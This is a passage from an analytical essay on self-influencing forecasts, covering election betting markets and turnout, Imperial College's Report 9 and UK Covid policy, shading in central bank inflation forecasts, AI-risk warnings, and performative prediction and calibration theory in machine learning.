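On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts led it to briefly give the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Little else was happening that night to explain the jump in yields, but traders may have misread the same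 partial counts themselves. Even if they did follow the forecast, this shows only that forecasts can affect prices, and leaves open whether prices can affect how people vote. Markets also don't always follow forecasting models. Gelman and colleagues noted that in 2020 markets gave Biden a 50 to 60% chance of winning, while models based on polls gave him 70 to 90%.

Nechepurenko also proposes an index to predict which price movements will affect behaviour. It multiplies how much of a movement persists, how far traders agree on its direction, and how widely positions are spread among them. Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by about 11 cents after the debate and again after the attempt on his life two weeks later. Only 2 cents of the first rise remained four hours after the debate, while the rise after the shooting lasted. The debate scores about 0.15 on the index and the shooting about 0.68.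 But Nechepurenko had no data on how concentrated positions were, so he assumed moderate concentration for every event. He also did not check the scores against what donors or journalists did next, so the index is still a hypothesis, which donation records could help test.

It is also unclear which price people would coordinate on, because the platforms often gave different probabilities for the same event. The outcome then depends on which platform each person follows, so R is no longer a function of one published figure. The platforms also differed in accuracy. Nechepurenko reports a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. By their measure, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi, a regulated exchange, and 67% on Polymarket, the most widely cited of the three. Sethi and colleagues (2025)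 dispute that kind of measure. They tested whether a trader who believed a forecast and bet on it would have made money, and by that test the markets did better than statistical models.

We can't tell from a famous miss whether publishing a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. Betting markets gave Remain a roughly 75% chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and Leave won. Some Remain supporters may have stayed at home because they expected to win, but forecasts of 75% should fail a quarter of the time even if they don't influence voters.

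### What this implies about R

A drop in turnout changes the winner only if one side's supporters stay home more than the other's. Suppose 52% of an electorate supports candidate A, 48% supports B, and 60% of each side would vote without a forecast. If a forecast lowers turnout by five points on both sides, A still gets 52% of the vote. But if a forecast that A has a 90% chance of winning lowers turnout by 6.9 points among only A's supporters, A gets 49% and loses.

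There is little evidence on whether the leading or trailing side reacts more to forecasts. In the voting game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players on the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. In their first experiment, though, win probabilities raised people's certainty more when their preferred candidate was ahead. Messing later reported in a blog post, *It's the Forecasts, not the Polls*, that a reanalysis had found lower voting among Democrats and Independents who saw a probabilistic forecast, but not among Republicans. He gave no figures, and subgroup differences found in reanalyses often fail to replicate.

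Published win probabilities may have lowered turnout for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. She said afterwards that people had apologised to her for not voting because they hadn't thought she needed them. The websites that published the probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected the leading candidate to win "by quite a bit". In surveys since 1952, people who expected this were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote. If that confidence lowered turnout by 2.5 points among 30% of Clinton's supporters, it lowered turnout on her side by 0.75 points, which would have reduced her margin by about 0.6 points in an evenly divided state with 60% turnout. That is more than the 0.2 points by which she lost Michigan, but less than the 0.7 by which she lost Pennsylvania or the 0.8 by which she lost Wisconsin, and Michigan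 alone would not have made her president. The true effect was probably smaller, since this calculation assumes that forecasts caused all of the confidence and that the confidence caused the whole 2.5-point difference in turnout.

Bandwagon voting has the opposite effect. The 2013 version of the French study, by Morton, Müller and colleagues, found that people who still turned out after seeing exit polls were more likely to vote for the expected winner. So a forecast that A is ahead can lose A votes through complacency and gain A votes through imitation. No study here measures both effects for the same published forecast in a real election, so even the sign of the slope is uncertain.

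The slope could also be steep. In the electorate above, suppose A's expected share is 52% with a standard deviation of two points, so A has an 84% chance of winning without a published forecast. If both sides' turnout falls equally, the slope of R is zero and 84% is still correct after publication. If only A's supporters react, and as strongly as the players in the game, publishing 84% lowers A's chance to 39%. The correct figure to publish is then about 66%, where the slope of R is −1.4, too steep for repeated revision to converge. If only one in ten of A's supporters sees the forecast, the correct figure is 81% and the slope is about −0.1, so publishing the private figure of 84% would do little harm.

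## How governments respond to forecasts made for them

A government can change a predicted outcome by itself, while a voter who reacts to a forecast changes the result by only one vote. When a forecast is made for a government, the response function R therefore depends on what a few people decide, sometimes within days. For example, on 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the Covid-19 pandemic, usually called Report 9, which projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nothing changed. The British government began to change its strategy the same day.

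### What Report 9 projected

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated a population of individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect an average of 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus and 2.2 million people would die in the United States. The death toll excluded any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

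The team then simulated several packages of measures for Great Britain, which had about 5,000 critical-care beds available even in an emergency.

| Measures | Deaths | Peak demand for critical-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | two-thirds lower |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
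| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

The second row is the best "mitigation" policy, which slows the epidemic without stopping its growth. The last two rows are "suppression" policies, which aim to make case numbers fall. Their ranges depend on how many new critical-care cases a week trigger distancing. Only the last package kept demand within capacity, and it required distancing for 71 to 78% of the two years simulated. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

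Each row is a conditional forecast that depends on assumptions about behaviour. The team assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate, that half of the affected households would comply with quarantine, and that distancing for everyone would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. These percentages did not depend on what people had read about the epidemic. For the first row, the team assumed no spontaneous change in behaviour, which it called unlikely.

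### Three routes from the model to the epidemic

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021) that the model could have influenced the epidemic through scientific advisers, ministers and the public.

Their account of the advisers draws on work by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) began by listing what various measures could achieve, without recommending a goal. By 9 March it was recommending mitigation but leaving the choice of measures open. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools. Birch suggests that some members may not have realised how far demand for critical care would exceed supply until they saw both on one graph.

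Ministers abandoned mitigation immediately after the report came out and adopted almost all of the team's recommended measures within days. The timing is strong evidence that the report influenced them, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the model. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the expected demand for critical care and the National Health Service had become more certain about its limits. Ministers could have learned about Italian hospitals without any model. The team also wrote that its results had been informing policy for weeks, so the forecast was already public before 16 March, in the sense used for the congestion charge.

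Van Basshuysen and colleagues call the third route more speculative. Under a rule that limits gatherings to two people, someone can meet a different friend every night or the same friend every time, and a frightened person is more likely to keep to the same friend. This choice affects how well distancing works, which is one of the three inputs that most influence the model's results. In many places people cut their contacts before any government told them to, but they may have been reacting to reported cases instead of model projections. The researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

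As with the congestion charge, forecasting each option separately accounts for the minister's choice but not for the public's reaction to the forecasts. If the forecast in the first row frightens people into keeping further apart than the model assumed, the forecast in every row that involves distancing becomes too pessimistic.

### Whether the projection failed

Far fewer than 510,000 people died in the first wave, and some critics concluded that the model had been too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the figure was a projection of what would happen under stated assumptions, not a prediction of what would actually happen. By changing policy, the report affected which projection the epidemic would most resemble. This did not make the other projections false, because the conditions they assumed never arose.

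I think this reply succeeds against the critics' comparison, but it also limits what anyone can claim for the report.

The forecast of 510,000 deaths was conditional on neither the government nor the public reacting, which was never likely in any country. Lucie White, one of the paper's authors, reports on the London School of Economics' Covid-19 blog that even Ferguson said this scenario was "never really going to happen". The figure doesn't estimate how many people would have died if the government had done nothing but the public had still reacted, so subtracting the actual deaths from it doesn't give the number of lives that government measures saved. People would have avoided some infections on their own, though overwhelmed hospitals would have added deaths that the figure left out.

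Nobody can observe what an unrestrained epidemic would have done, but researchers can check some of the projection's inputs. The team gave a 95% credible interval of 0.4 to 1.4% for the share of infected people who would die. With the same number of infections, that range gives between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths in the first row. Better data on fatality can narrow the range. Researchers can also compare the projection for the adopted policy with what happened, although they then have to separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed.

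In autumn 2020 SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, again on the basis of modelling, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think scepticism about the Imperial projections may have contributed to the refusal. If so, the response to those projections reduced trust in later modelling by making them appear to have failed.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, argues that an analysis made to inform a decision should not try to predict that decision. A poker player deciding whether to fold wants to know her odds if she stays in, and a friend's prediction that she will probably fold doesn't help her. Kucharski contributed to about forty reports for a British government advisory group on Covid-19, and hardly any contained a forecast. He also warns that forecasts can give circular reassurance, because a modeller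 who assumes that people won't let an epidemic get out of hand will never predict a bad outcome, and a minister who reads the result may see no reason to act.

This is a good argument for leaving the minister's choice out of the model, but it doesn't apply to the public's reaction. A minister considering distancing needs to know how many people will comply. A commenter on Kucharski's post made the same distinction and added that other people's responses would be useful but hard to model.

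### An epidemic that reacts to its own forecast

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, built a small model in which people do react. It divides the population into those who can still catch the disease, those infected, and those who have recovered or died. The contact rate k, which determines how fast the disease spreads, starts at 1. One tenth of infected people recover or die per unit of time.

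At each moment a forecaster calculates the largest share of the population that will be infected at once if the contact rate stays where it is. With these numbers the forecast is

p = 1 − (1 + ln 10k) / 10k,

which is 67% when k = 1. People who read the forecast move towards a new contact rate of 1 − 0.8p², so a worse forecast makes them more cautious. At 67% they aim for a contact rate of 0.64. As they cut their contacts, the forecaster recalculates and publishes a lower peak, which makes them aim for a somewhat higher rate than before. The two meet at a contact rate of about 0.72 and a forecast of 59%. If people react fast enough, the actual peak is also about 59%, or 12% lower than if nobody had reacted.

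Record and Pershing compared this with a population that reacts to the current number of infections. Its peak fell by only about 8%. At the start one person in a thousand is infected, which gives people almost no reason to change, and even when 30% are infected they aim only for a contact rate of 0.93. People who read the forecast have a reason to act from the first day, so a delay matters less. When the reaction takes about ten units of time, as long as the average infection, they still get most of the benefit, while people who react to current infections barely lower the peak.

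The forecast and the contact rate always settle in this model, because the forecast depends only on the contact rate and people adjust gradually. They could oscillate if people adjusted fully between forecasts and reacted more sharply. Suppose everyone cut the contact rate to 0.2 whenever the forecast exceeded 40% and returned to 1 whenever it did not. The first forecast would be 67%, people would cut their contacts, and the next would be 15%. People would then resume normal contact, and the forecast would return to 67%. If people adjusted fully but had Record and Pershing's milder response, successive forecasts would be 67%, 55%, 60% and 58%, approaching 59%.

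The researchers also tested wrong forecasts, from 0.4 to 1.6 times the calculated figure. Overestimates lowered the peak further, and underestimates raised it. If people react at once, multiplying every forecast by 1.6 produces a published peak of about 78% and an actual peak of about 49%, while multiplying by 0.4 produces a published peak of 26% and an actual peak of 66%. An exaggerated forecast would be less accurate but would prevent infections, which raises the question of whether it is acceptable for modellers to try to influence people. Record and Pershing note that a forecaster who has to issue a series of forecasts may lose people's trust by exaggerating.

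The 12% is only an illustration, since it depends on the response Record and Pershing chose, and they assumed that worse news makes people more careful. Another model, from *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves*, suggests that a stronger response does not always lower the peak when people are under strong pressure to conform to their group. Record and Pershing's forecaster also leaves out how many people are already immune, so its forecasts never show that the danger has passed. In more detailed models, people can relax and start a new wave. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, describe plateaus and oscillations that arise when awareness of the disease changes behaviour.

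### Why an accurate forecaster may report a biased number

Record and Pershing's forecaster does not try to anticipate the response to the forecast. Central bank staff have good reason to try, because a committee uses their inflation forecast to set interest rates, which then affect inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) shows that if the staff are unsure how strongly the committee will react, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is biased.

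Suppose inflation will be 4% if the central bank does nothing, and its target is 2%. The committee takes the staff's forecast at face value and is equally likely to do nothing or to lower inflation by the whole gap between the forecast and the target. If the staff forecast 3.33%, inflation will be either 4% or 2.67%. The average is 3.33%, so the forecast is unbiased, but it misses by 0.67 percentage points either way, and its average squared error is 0.44.

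If the staff forecast 3.2%, the committee has a smaller gap to close, and inflation will be either 4% or 2.8%. The average outcome is now 3.4%, which is 0.2 points above the forecast. But the forecast misses by either 0.8 or 0.4 points, so its average squared error is only 0.40. The lower forecast does better because it brings the two possible outcomes closer together.

The general result takes a few lines. Let d be the gap between the target and the inflation that would occur without action, and let g be the gap between the target and the forecast. The committee lowers inflation by xg, where x has mean μ and variance τ². Leaving aside unpredictable shocks, inflation minus the forecast is d − (1 + x)g, and the average squared error is

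[d − (1 + μ)g]² + τ²g².

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the uncertainty that the forecast creates by prompting an unpredictable reaction. An unbiased forecaster sets g = d/(1 + μ), which makes the first term zero. Reducing g slightly from there adds almost nothing to the first term but clearly lowers the second. The sum is smallest when

g = (1 + μ)d / [(1 + μ)² + τ²],

which leaves an average error of τ²d / [(1 + μ)² + τ²]. In the example μ = 0.5, τ² = 0.25 and d = 2, so g = 1.2 and the average error is 0.2.

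The best forecast therefore lies closer to the target than the inflation the staff expect. They forecast too low when inflation would otherwise be above target, and too high when it would be below. This happens only if the committee reacts to the forecast and the staff are uncertain how strongly it will react. If the committee always removed exactly half of the gap, the staff could publish 3.33% and be right, as the 1954 theorem implies. If the committee were unpredictable but ignored the forecast, the staff could not reduce the uncertainty by changing their forecast, so they would do best to report the average.

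A committee that knows its staff shade their forecasts can work back to the staff's original figure, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias can survive this correction. For example, if the committee is equally likely to remove 30% or 70% of the gap, the staff's forecast is off by about 0.03 points on average when the committee takes it at face value, and by about 0.08 when the committee correctly allows for the shading. If the committee instead removes either all of the gap or none of it, there is no equilibrium in which it correctly allows for the shading, because the staff would always do better to shade more than the committee allows for.

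### What this means for tests of Federal Reserve forecasts

Economists often test forecasts by fitting a line that predicts actual inflation from forecast inflation, a method named after Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz. If the forecasts don't affect inflation, those that minimize expected squared error give a line with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1. When the line is different, economists have usually concluded that the forecasters were irrational or minded errors in one direction more than the other.

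The staff in the first example would fail this test. When their forecast is 1.2 points above target, inflation is 1.4 points above target on average, so the slope is about 1.17. Yet no other forecast would have had a smaller average squared error.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu apply this idea to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets US interest rates. They examined its inflation forecasts for four quarters ahead, using ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The forecasts were biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias changed. The slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again by the end of the 1990s. It fell below zero by the mid-2000s and was later indistinguishable from zero. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan had found a similar change around 2005 and interpreted it as a breakdown of rationality.

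The model naturally explains why the bias changes direction, since it predicts that staff will forecast too low when inflation pressure is above target and too high when it is below. Its explanation of the slope is less convincing. When the committee reads the forecast correctly, the slope equals (1 − μ)/c, where c is the change in the forecast for each point of underlying inflation. In the model's equilibrium, this is below 1 only if c is negative. The staff would therefore have to forecast lower inflation when underlying pressure was higher, and the committee would have to know to read the forecast in reverse. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu acknowledge that a negative c may seem odd, but point out that the forecast includes the committee's expected intervention. Even so, it would be strange for staff to brief a committee this way for a decade.

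It is also unclear how far the staff predict the committee's reaction. Economists often treat Greenbook forecasts as conditional on an assumed path of interest rates. If they are, the model doesn't apply. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that the staff choose the path with some care and then adjust the forecast by judgement, so it may still reflect the expected reaction. They do not claim that feedback is the only explanation.

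Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, report that the staff greatly underestimated the surge in inflation after the pandemic. The model predicts an error in that direction when inflation is above target, but the direction alone is not enough to confirm the model. The staff responded by seeking better data on imbalances between supply and demand, which suggests that they had misread the economy. A better test would be whether the bias shrinks in periods when the committee is easier to predict.

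### Warnings about advanced AI

The blogger unfoldingatlas argues in *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* that predictions of disaster from AI, like those about climate change and pandemics, probably make the disaster less likely by prompting regulation and other precautions. The post recommends conditional forecasts, which would let an expert warn of disaster if nobody responds and still accurately forecast what will happen if people do respond.

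Conditional forecasts would also clear up some disagreements. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% without strict regulation and 5% with it. The one who thinks strict regulation is 90% likely will give an overall chance of 8.5%, and the one who thinks it is 10% likely will give 36.5%. This looks like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but the forecasts differ only because the experts expect different things of governments.

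A government that reads a forecast that powerful AI is close may regulate its own companies, or it may hurry them along for fear that a rival country will get there first. In the second case the forecast is self-fulfilling, because it brings powerful AI closer. Forecasting the result of each of the government's options separately solves less of the problem here than it did for Report 9, because each result depends on what the rival does, and the rival may be reading the same forecast.

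The blog post doesn't measure either effect, and both would be hard to measure. Westwood and colleagues were able to show different forecasts to different players and compare how many voted. But only a few governments matter most to AI development, and nobody can keep a widely published forecast from half of them.

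## Learning from data that earlier forecasts have changed

A forecaster who cannot withhold a forecast from half of its readers can still learn from what happened after earlier forecasts. Companies that use machine learning do this routinely when they retrain a model on newer data because its predictions have got worse. If the model is performative, though, the newer data partly reflect its own earlier predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model and how good that model is.

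### A model and the data it produces

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its prediction for each case. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. It plays the same role as the response function R, but R gave only a single probability or average, while D(θ) also describes how much the outcomes vary and the characteristics of the people concerned, which using the model can change. For example, loan applicants who know that a bank's model counts open credit lines may close some before they apply.

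The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is one case, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts it, for example by the squared error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to D(θ), the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

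Stable and optimal models can differ even when the model is a single number. Suppose a city publishes a monthly forecast θ of how far its congestion charge will cut traffic, in per cent. When residents expect a bigger cut, more of them buy bus passes and more firms book fixed delivery slots, so traffic falls further and varies less from month to month. Let the cut have mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance 30 − θ. The average squared error is the squared gap between the mean and the forecast, plus the variance:

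PR(θ) = (10 − 0.5θ)² + 30 − θ.

| Published forecast | Average cut | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 130 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 15 | 21.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 14.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 22 | 21 | 8 | 9 |
| 24 | 22 | 6 | 10 |

The forecast that minimizes squared error on a set of outcomes is their average. If an analyst first publishes a forecast of 0, the average cut is 10, so she publishes 10 next. She then publishes 15, then 17.5, and her forecasts approach 20. A forecast of 20 is stable because the average cut is 20 when she publishes it.

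A forecast of 22 has the lowest average squared error, even though the average cut is then 21. Being too high by 1 adds 1 to the squared error, but publishing the forecast lowers the variance from 10 to 8. The forecast scores better because it makes traffic more predictable, much as the central bank staff gained by shading their inflation forecasts.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues states that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

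- ε, the sensitivity of the population. It limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
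- β, the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

For the squared error (θ − y)², the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. The city meets this condition, since ε is at most about 0.55 if the monthly cuts follow a bell curve and the forecasts stay below 25.

The proof bounds how much each retraining changes the model. When the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. When the data move by one unit, the best-fitting model changes by at most β/γ. Each retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before, and if εβ/γ is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero. After k rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. Unlike a forecaster who solves R(p) = p on paper, one who retrains never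 has to know how people react.

Every assumption of the theorem is necessary, including the strong convexity of the loss. Suppose the loss is the forecast multiplied by the outcome, forecasts must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is one hundredth of the last published forecast. The best forecast is −1 when the outcome is positive and 1 when it is negative, so retraining flips between −1 and 1 forever, even though forecasts barely affect the outcome. Large neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

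A second theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. A stable model is therefore close to optimal when people barely react to it.

An example about biased coins from the same paper shows this for probabilities. Applied to congestion charges, the example has two groups of cities, one with strong public support and one with weak support. An analyst publishes ½ + θ as the charge's chance of survival in the first group and ½ − θ in the second. The true chances are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25, which match the true chances exactly. The optimal forecasts are 0.83 and 0.17, while the true chances are 0.77 and 0.23. This exaggeration improves the average Brier score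 only from 0.188 to 0.183. If ε is 0.05 instead, the stable and optimal forecasts differ by about one percentage point.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the difference between stability and optimality to separate two ways of predicting well. Suppose a model φ is in use and someone replaces it with θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on the data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

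The first term is the new model's loss on the data the old model produced, and reducing it is called learning. Steering means reducing the term in brackets, which is the change in the new model's loss once the data respond to that model.

When the city's analyst changes her forecast from 0 to 10, she improves by learning. Her average squared error on the existing data falls from 130 to 30, but residents react to the new forecast and the actual error is 45. When she changes it from 20 to 22, she improves only by steering. Her error on the existing data rises from 10 to 14, but publishing the new forecast changes the traffic, which reduces the error by 5, to 9.

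Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never count against the model. An analyst who publishes 20 every month sees cuts that average 20 and has no reason to try 22. She can check from her own records that 20 is stable, but to find out whether it is optimal, she has to know what would happen after forecasts she has never published. Some methods search for the optimum by trying different models and using a known limit on ε to rule out those that cannot do better. To use such a method, a public forecaster would have to publish figures she doesn't believe and see what effect they have.

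The lower error at 22 happens to come with a bigger cut in traffic, which the council presumably wants, but the error measures how predictable traffic is, not how much it falls. Suppose a bigger forecast made traffic more erratic, with a variance of 10 + θ. The stable forecast would still be 20, but the lowest error would be at 18, where the average cut is 19. A model that minimised its error would then make the policy cut traffic slightly less than it would at the stable forecast.

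A city could instead reward its model for cutting traffic as well as for accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak take from Khosrowi two views of a model's influence on what it predicts. The appraisal view holds that this influence can be a benefit to judge and use, and the mitigation view holds that modellers should counteract it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, since the first can let values shape a model until nobody trusts it and the second can give up real benefits. The objection to the appraisal view is strong in the city's case, because residents read "22%" as an estimate of what will happen and would probably stop reacting to it if they learned that the council had chosen it for its effect.

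### Calibration under any response

The retraining theorem fails when even a tiny change in the forecast can abruptly change how people respond, as happens when a government acts only on forecasts above a threshold. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster who may randomise can still be calibrated, however people respond to the forecasts.

The proof reduces the problem to online calibration, which looks harder. In online calibration, an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome, and can pick it to make the forecast wrong. Some algorithms keep the forecaster calibrated in the long run against any opponent. A population that reacts to forecasts, however abruptly, is one such opponent, and is usually less hostile than the worst case.

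One of these algorithms, K29, adds up past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each figure p it could publish next, giving more weight to similar cases and to forecasts close to p. The total is positive if forecasts near p have been too low and negative if they have been too high. If forecasts near 1 have not been too high, K29 publishes 1, and if forecasts near 0 have not been too low, it publishes 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so K29 publishes a figure in between where the total is zero. The same crossing argument proved the 1954 theorem, but here the curve is continuous because of the weights the forecaster chooses, so people's reactions need not be continuous.

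After n rounds the forecaster has n forecasting rules, one from each round. For each new case, she picks a rule at random and publishes its forecast. Her calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. She can also require calibration within groups, such as large cities or cities with good bus services. Perdomo proves that, for outcomes that either happen or don't, forecasts that pass enough of these calibration tests are also performatively stable.

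The guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. In the pandemic example, the government prevents the wave whenever the forecast is above 0.5. If a forecaster publishes 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, a wave comes half the time, and anyone who rounds her forecasts will find them calibrated. But a wave follows every forecast of 0.5 and no forecast of 0.501, so an official who knows the threshold can tell from the forecast whether a wave will come. By the strict definition of calibration, both forecasts are wrong by about 0.5.

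Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts may be useless. In his example, an event's true probability is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it passes every smooth test as closely as she likes, but her average squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible in this example. Her forecasts barely vary, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always publishing 0 or always publishing 1 would reduce her error to 0.01, and the event would happen 1% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

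Few populations follow forecasts that closely, though depositors in a bank run might. This extreme example shows that calibration measures only how well forecasts agree with outcomes. It doesn't distinguish a forecast that makes the outcome more certain from one that leaves its probability at 50%. The error score is lower for the first forecast, but it is the same for forecasts of 0 and 1.

### Measuring the effect from past forecasts

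To foresee how a new model will affect outcomes, a forecaster needs to know how predictions change outcomes, and her records may not be enough to estimate this. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records are enough. The quantity to estimate is the average outcome for cases with characteristics x if their prediction were set to a chosen value, regardless of what the old model would have predicted.

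The usual obstacle to measuring a forecast's influence is that the old model gave identical cases identical predictions. Suppose an analyst always published a city's level of public support, s, as the chance that its charge would survive, and charges in fact survived with probability 0.1 + 0.8s. Support alone may have contributed the 0.8s, or support and the forecast may have contributed 0.4s each. The records would be the same either way, and the difference would appear only when she changed her model. If she now publishes figures 0.2 lower, the chance of survival doesn't change in the first case and falls by 0.08 in the second. A model trained only on characteristics and outcomes would miss that fall. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the extra loss from such a change grows with the square of the forecast's influence and the square of the distance between the old and new predictions.

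They give three conditions under which past data can reveal the effect:

- The old model added some randomness to its predictions, perhaps to protect privacy, so similar cases received different ones.
- The old model was overparameterised, which means more complex than the direct link between characteristics and outcomes. If outcomes follow the model's odd bends, the predictions must be causing them.
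- The predictions came in steps, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Cases just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off reveals the effect of the label.

All three require a record of the predictions as well as the outcomes. Predictions are easy to record at the time but impossible to reconstruct later if the model has changed. All three also assume that a prediction affects only the case it is about. This is plausible for a pupil whose school offers extra help after a poor forecast, provided the help isn't taken from another pupil, but much less plausible for a congestion charge, because other councils will read the forecast too.

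### What carries over to policy

The theory suits a model that makes thousands of similar predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that in macroeconomics a central forecast affects the whole economy, while in machine learning each person responds to a prediction about their own case. A major policy forecast is like the macroeconomic one, so it yields few data to learn from.

Retraining is slow even when the theorem applies. The city's analyst needs five revisions to get from a first forecast of 0 to within one point of 20, which would take ten years if each forecast concerned traffic two years later. This estimate also assumes that she can measure the average cut exactly after each forecast, but she sees only one noisy outcome. Retraining still converges with one observation per forecast if she makes her revisions smaller and smaller, but even with the best step sizes she would need about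 40 forecasts to be typically within a point of 20. That would take a little over three years if she forecast traffic monthly, or eighty years if each forecast looked two years ahead.

Calibration takes even longer. Under the bound that Perdomo proves for K29, a forecaster needs about 25,000 rounds to be 95% sure that her forecasts are right on average to within five percentage points. She would probably do better than this worst case, but even a pollster estimating a fixed share to that accuracy needs to survey about 400 people, and no government makes 400 comparable decisions about congestion charges.

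The distribution map also depends only on the published model, so publishing the same model twice must produce the same data twice. But a council that published "20%" before an election and again after a bus strike would probably not expect the same response. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that adapt gradually, where the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. This extension accounts for habits that change slowly, but not for elections and strikes, which change the response for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

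The framework also omits the option of publishing nothing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that D(θ) is defined only for models in use, so the 2020 framework cannot express the effect of using a model compared with using none. In the city, a forecast of 0 leads to an average cut of 10, but telling people that the charge will do nothing may discourage them more than publishing no forecast would. A council deciding whether to publish also needs to know what would happen if it didn't.

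Tests on real populations are scarce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has collected a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording what followed. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the map would cover only the models someone had tried. Most experiments instead add an assumed reaction to a fixed set of real data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for instance, used real credit records but wrote a formula for how applicants would change their features in response to the bank's model. Such experiments can show that an algorithm copes with the assumed reaction, but they provide no evidence that people react that way. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention two studies that use real data to examine predictions that affect only outcomes, including one of public schools in Wisconsin.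 Neither study was mainly about performative prediction, and their data are not public.

Forecasts that agencies repeat often, such as those for traffic, are the best candidates for these methods. They may not need a special method, since Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that a good model trained on plenty of past traffic already captures how drivers respond. For rarer decisions, a forecaster could pool similar cases and look for jumps in outcomes where the published forecast jumps. If she rounds every survival forecast to the nearest ten per cent, cities at 0.64 and 0.66 receive forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7. If the slope of R is 0.5, the survival rates of their charges should differ by about five percentage points. To detect a gap that small reliably, she would need about 1,500 cities on each side of the cut-off. No country has that many cities with congestion charges, although a school system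 could find enough pupils for a similar test.

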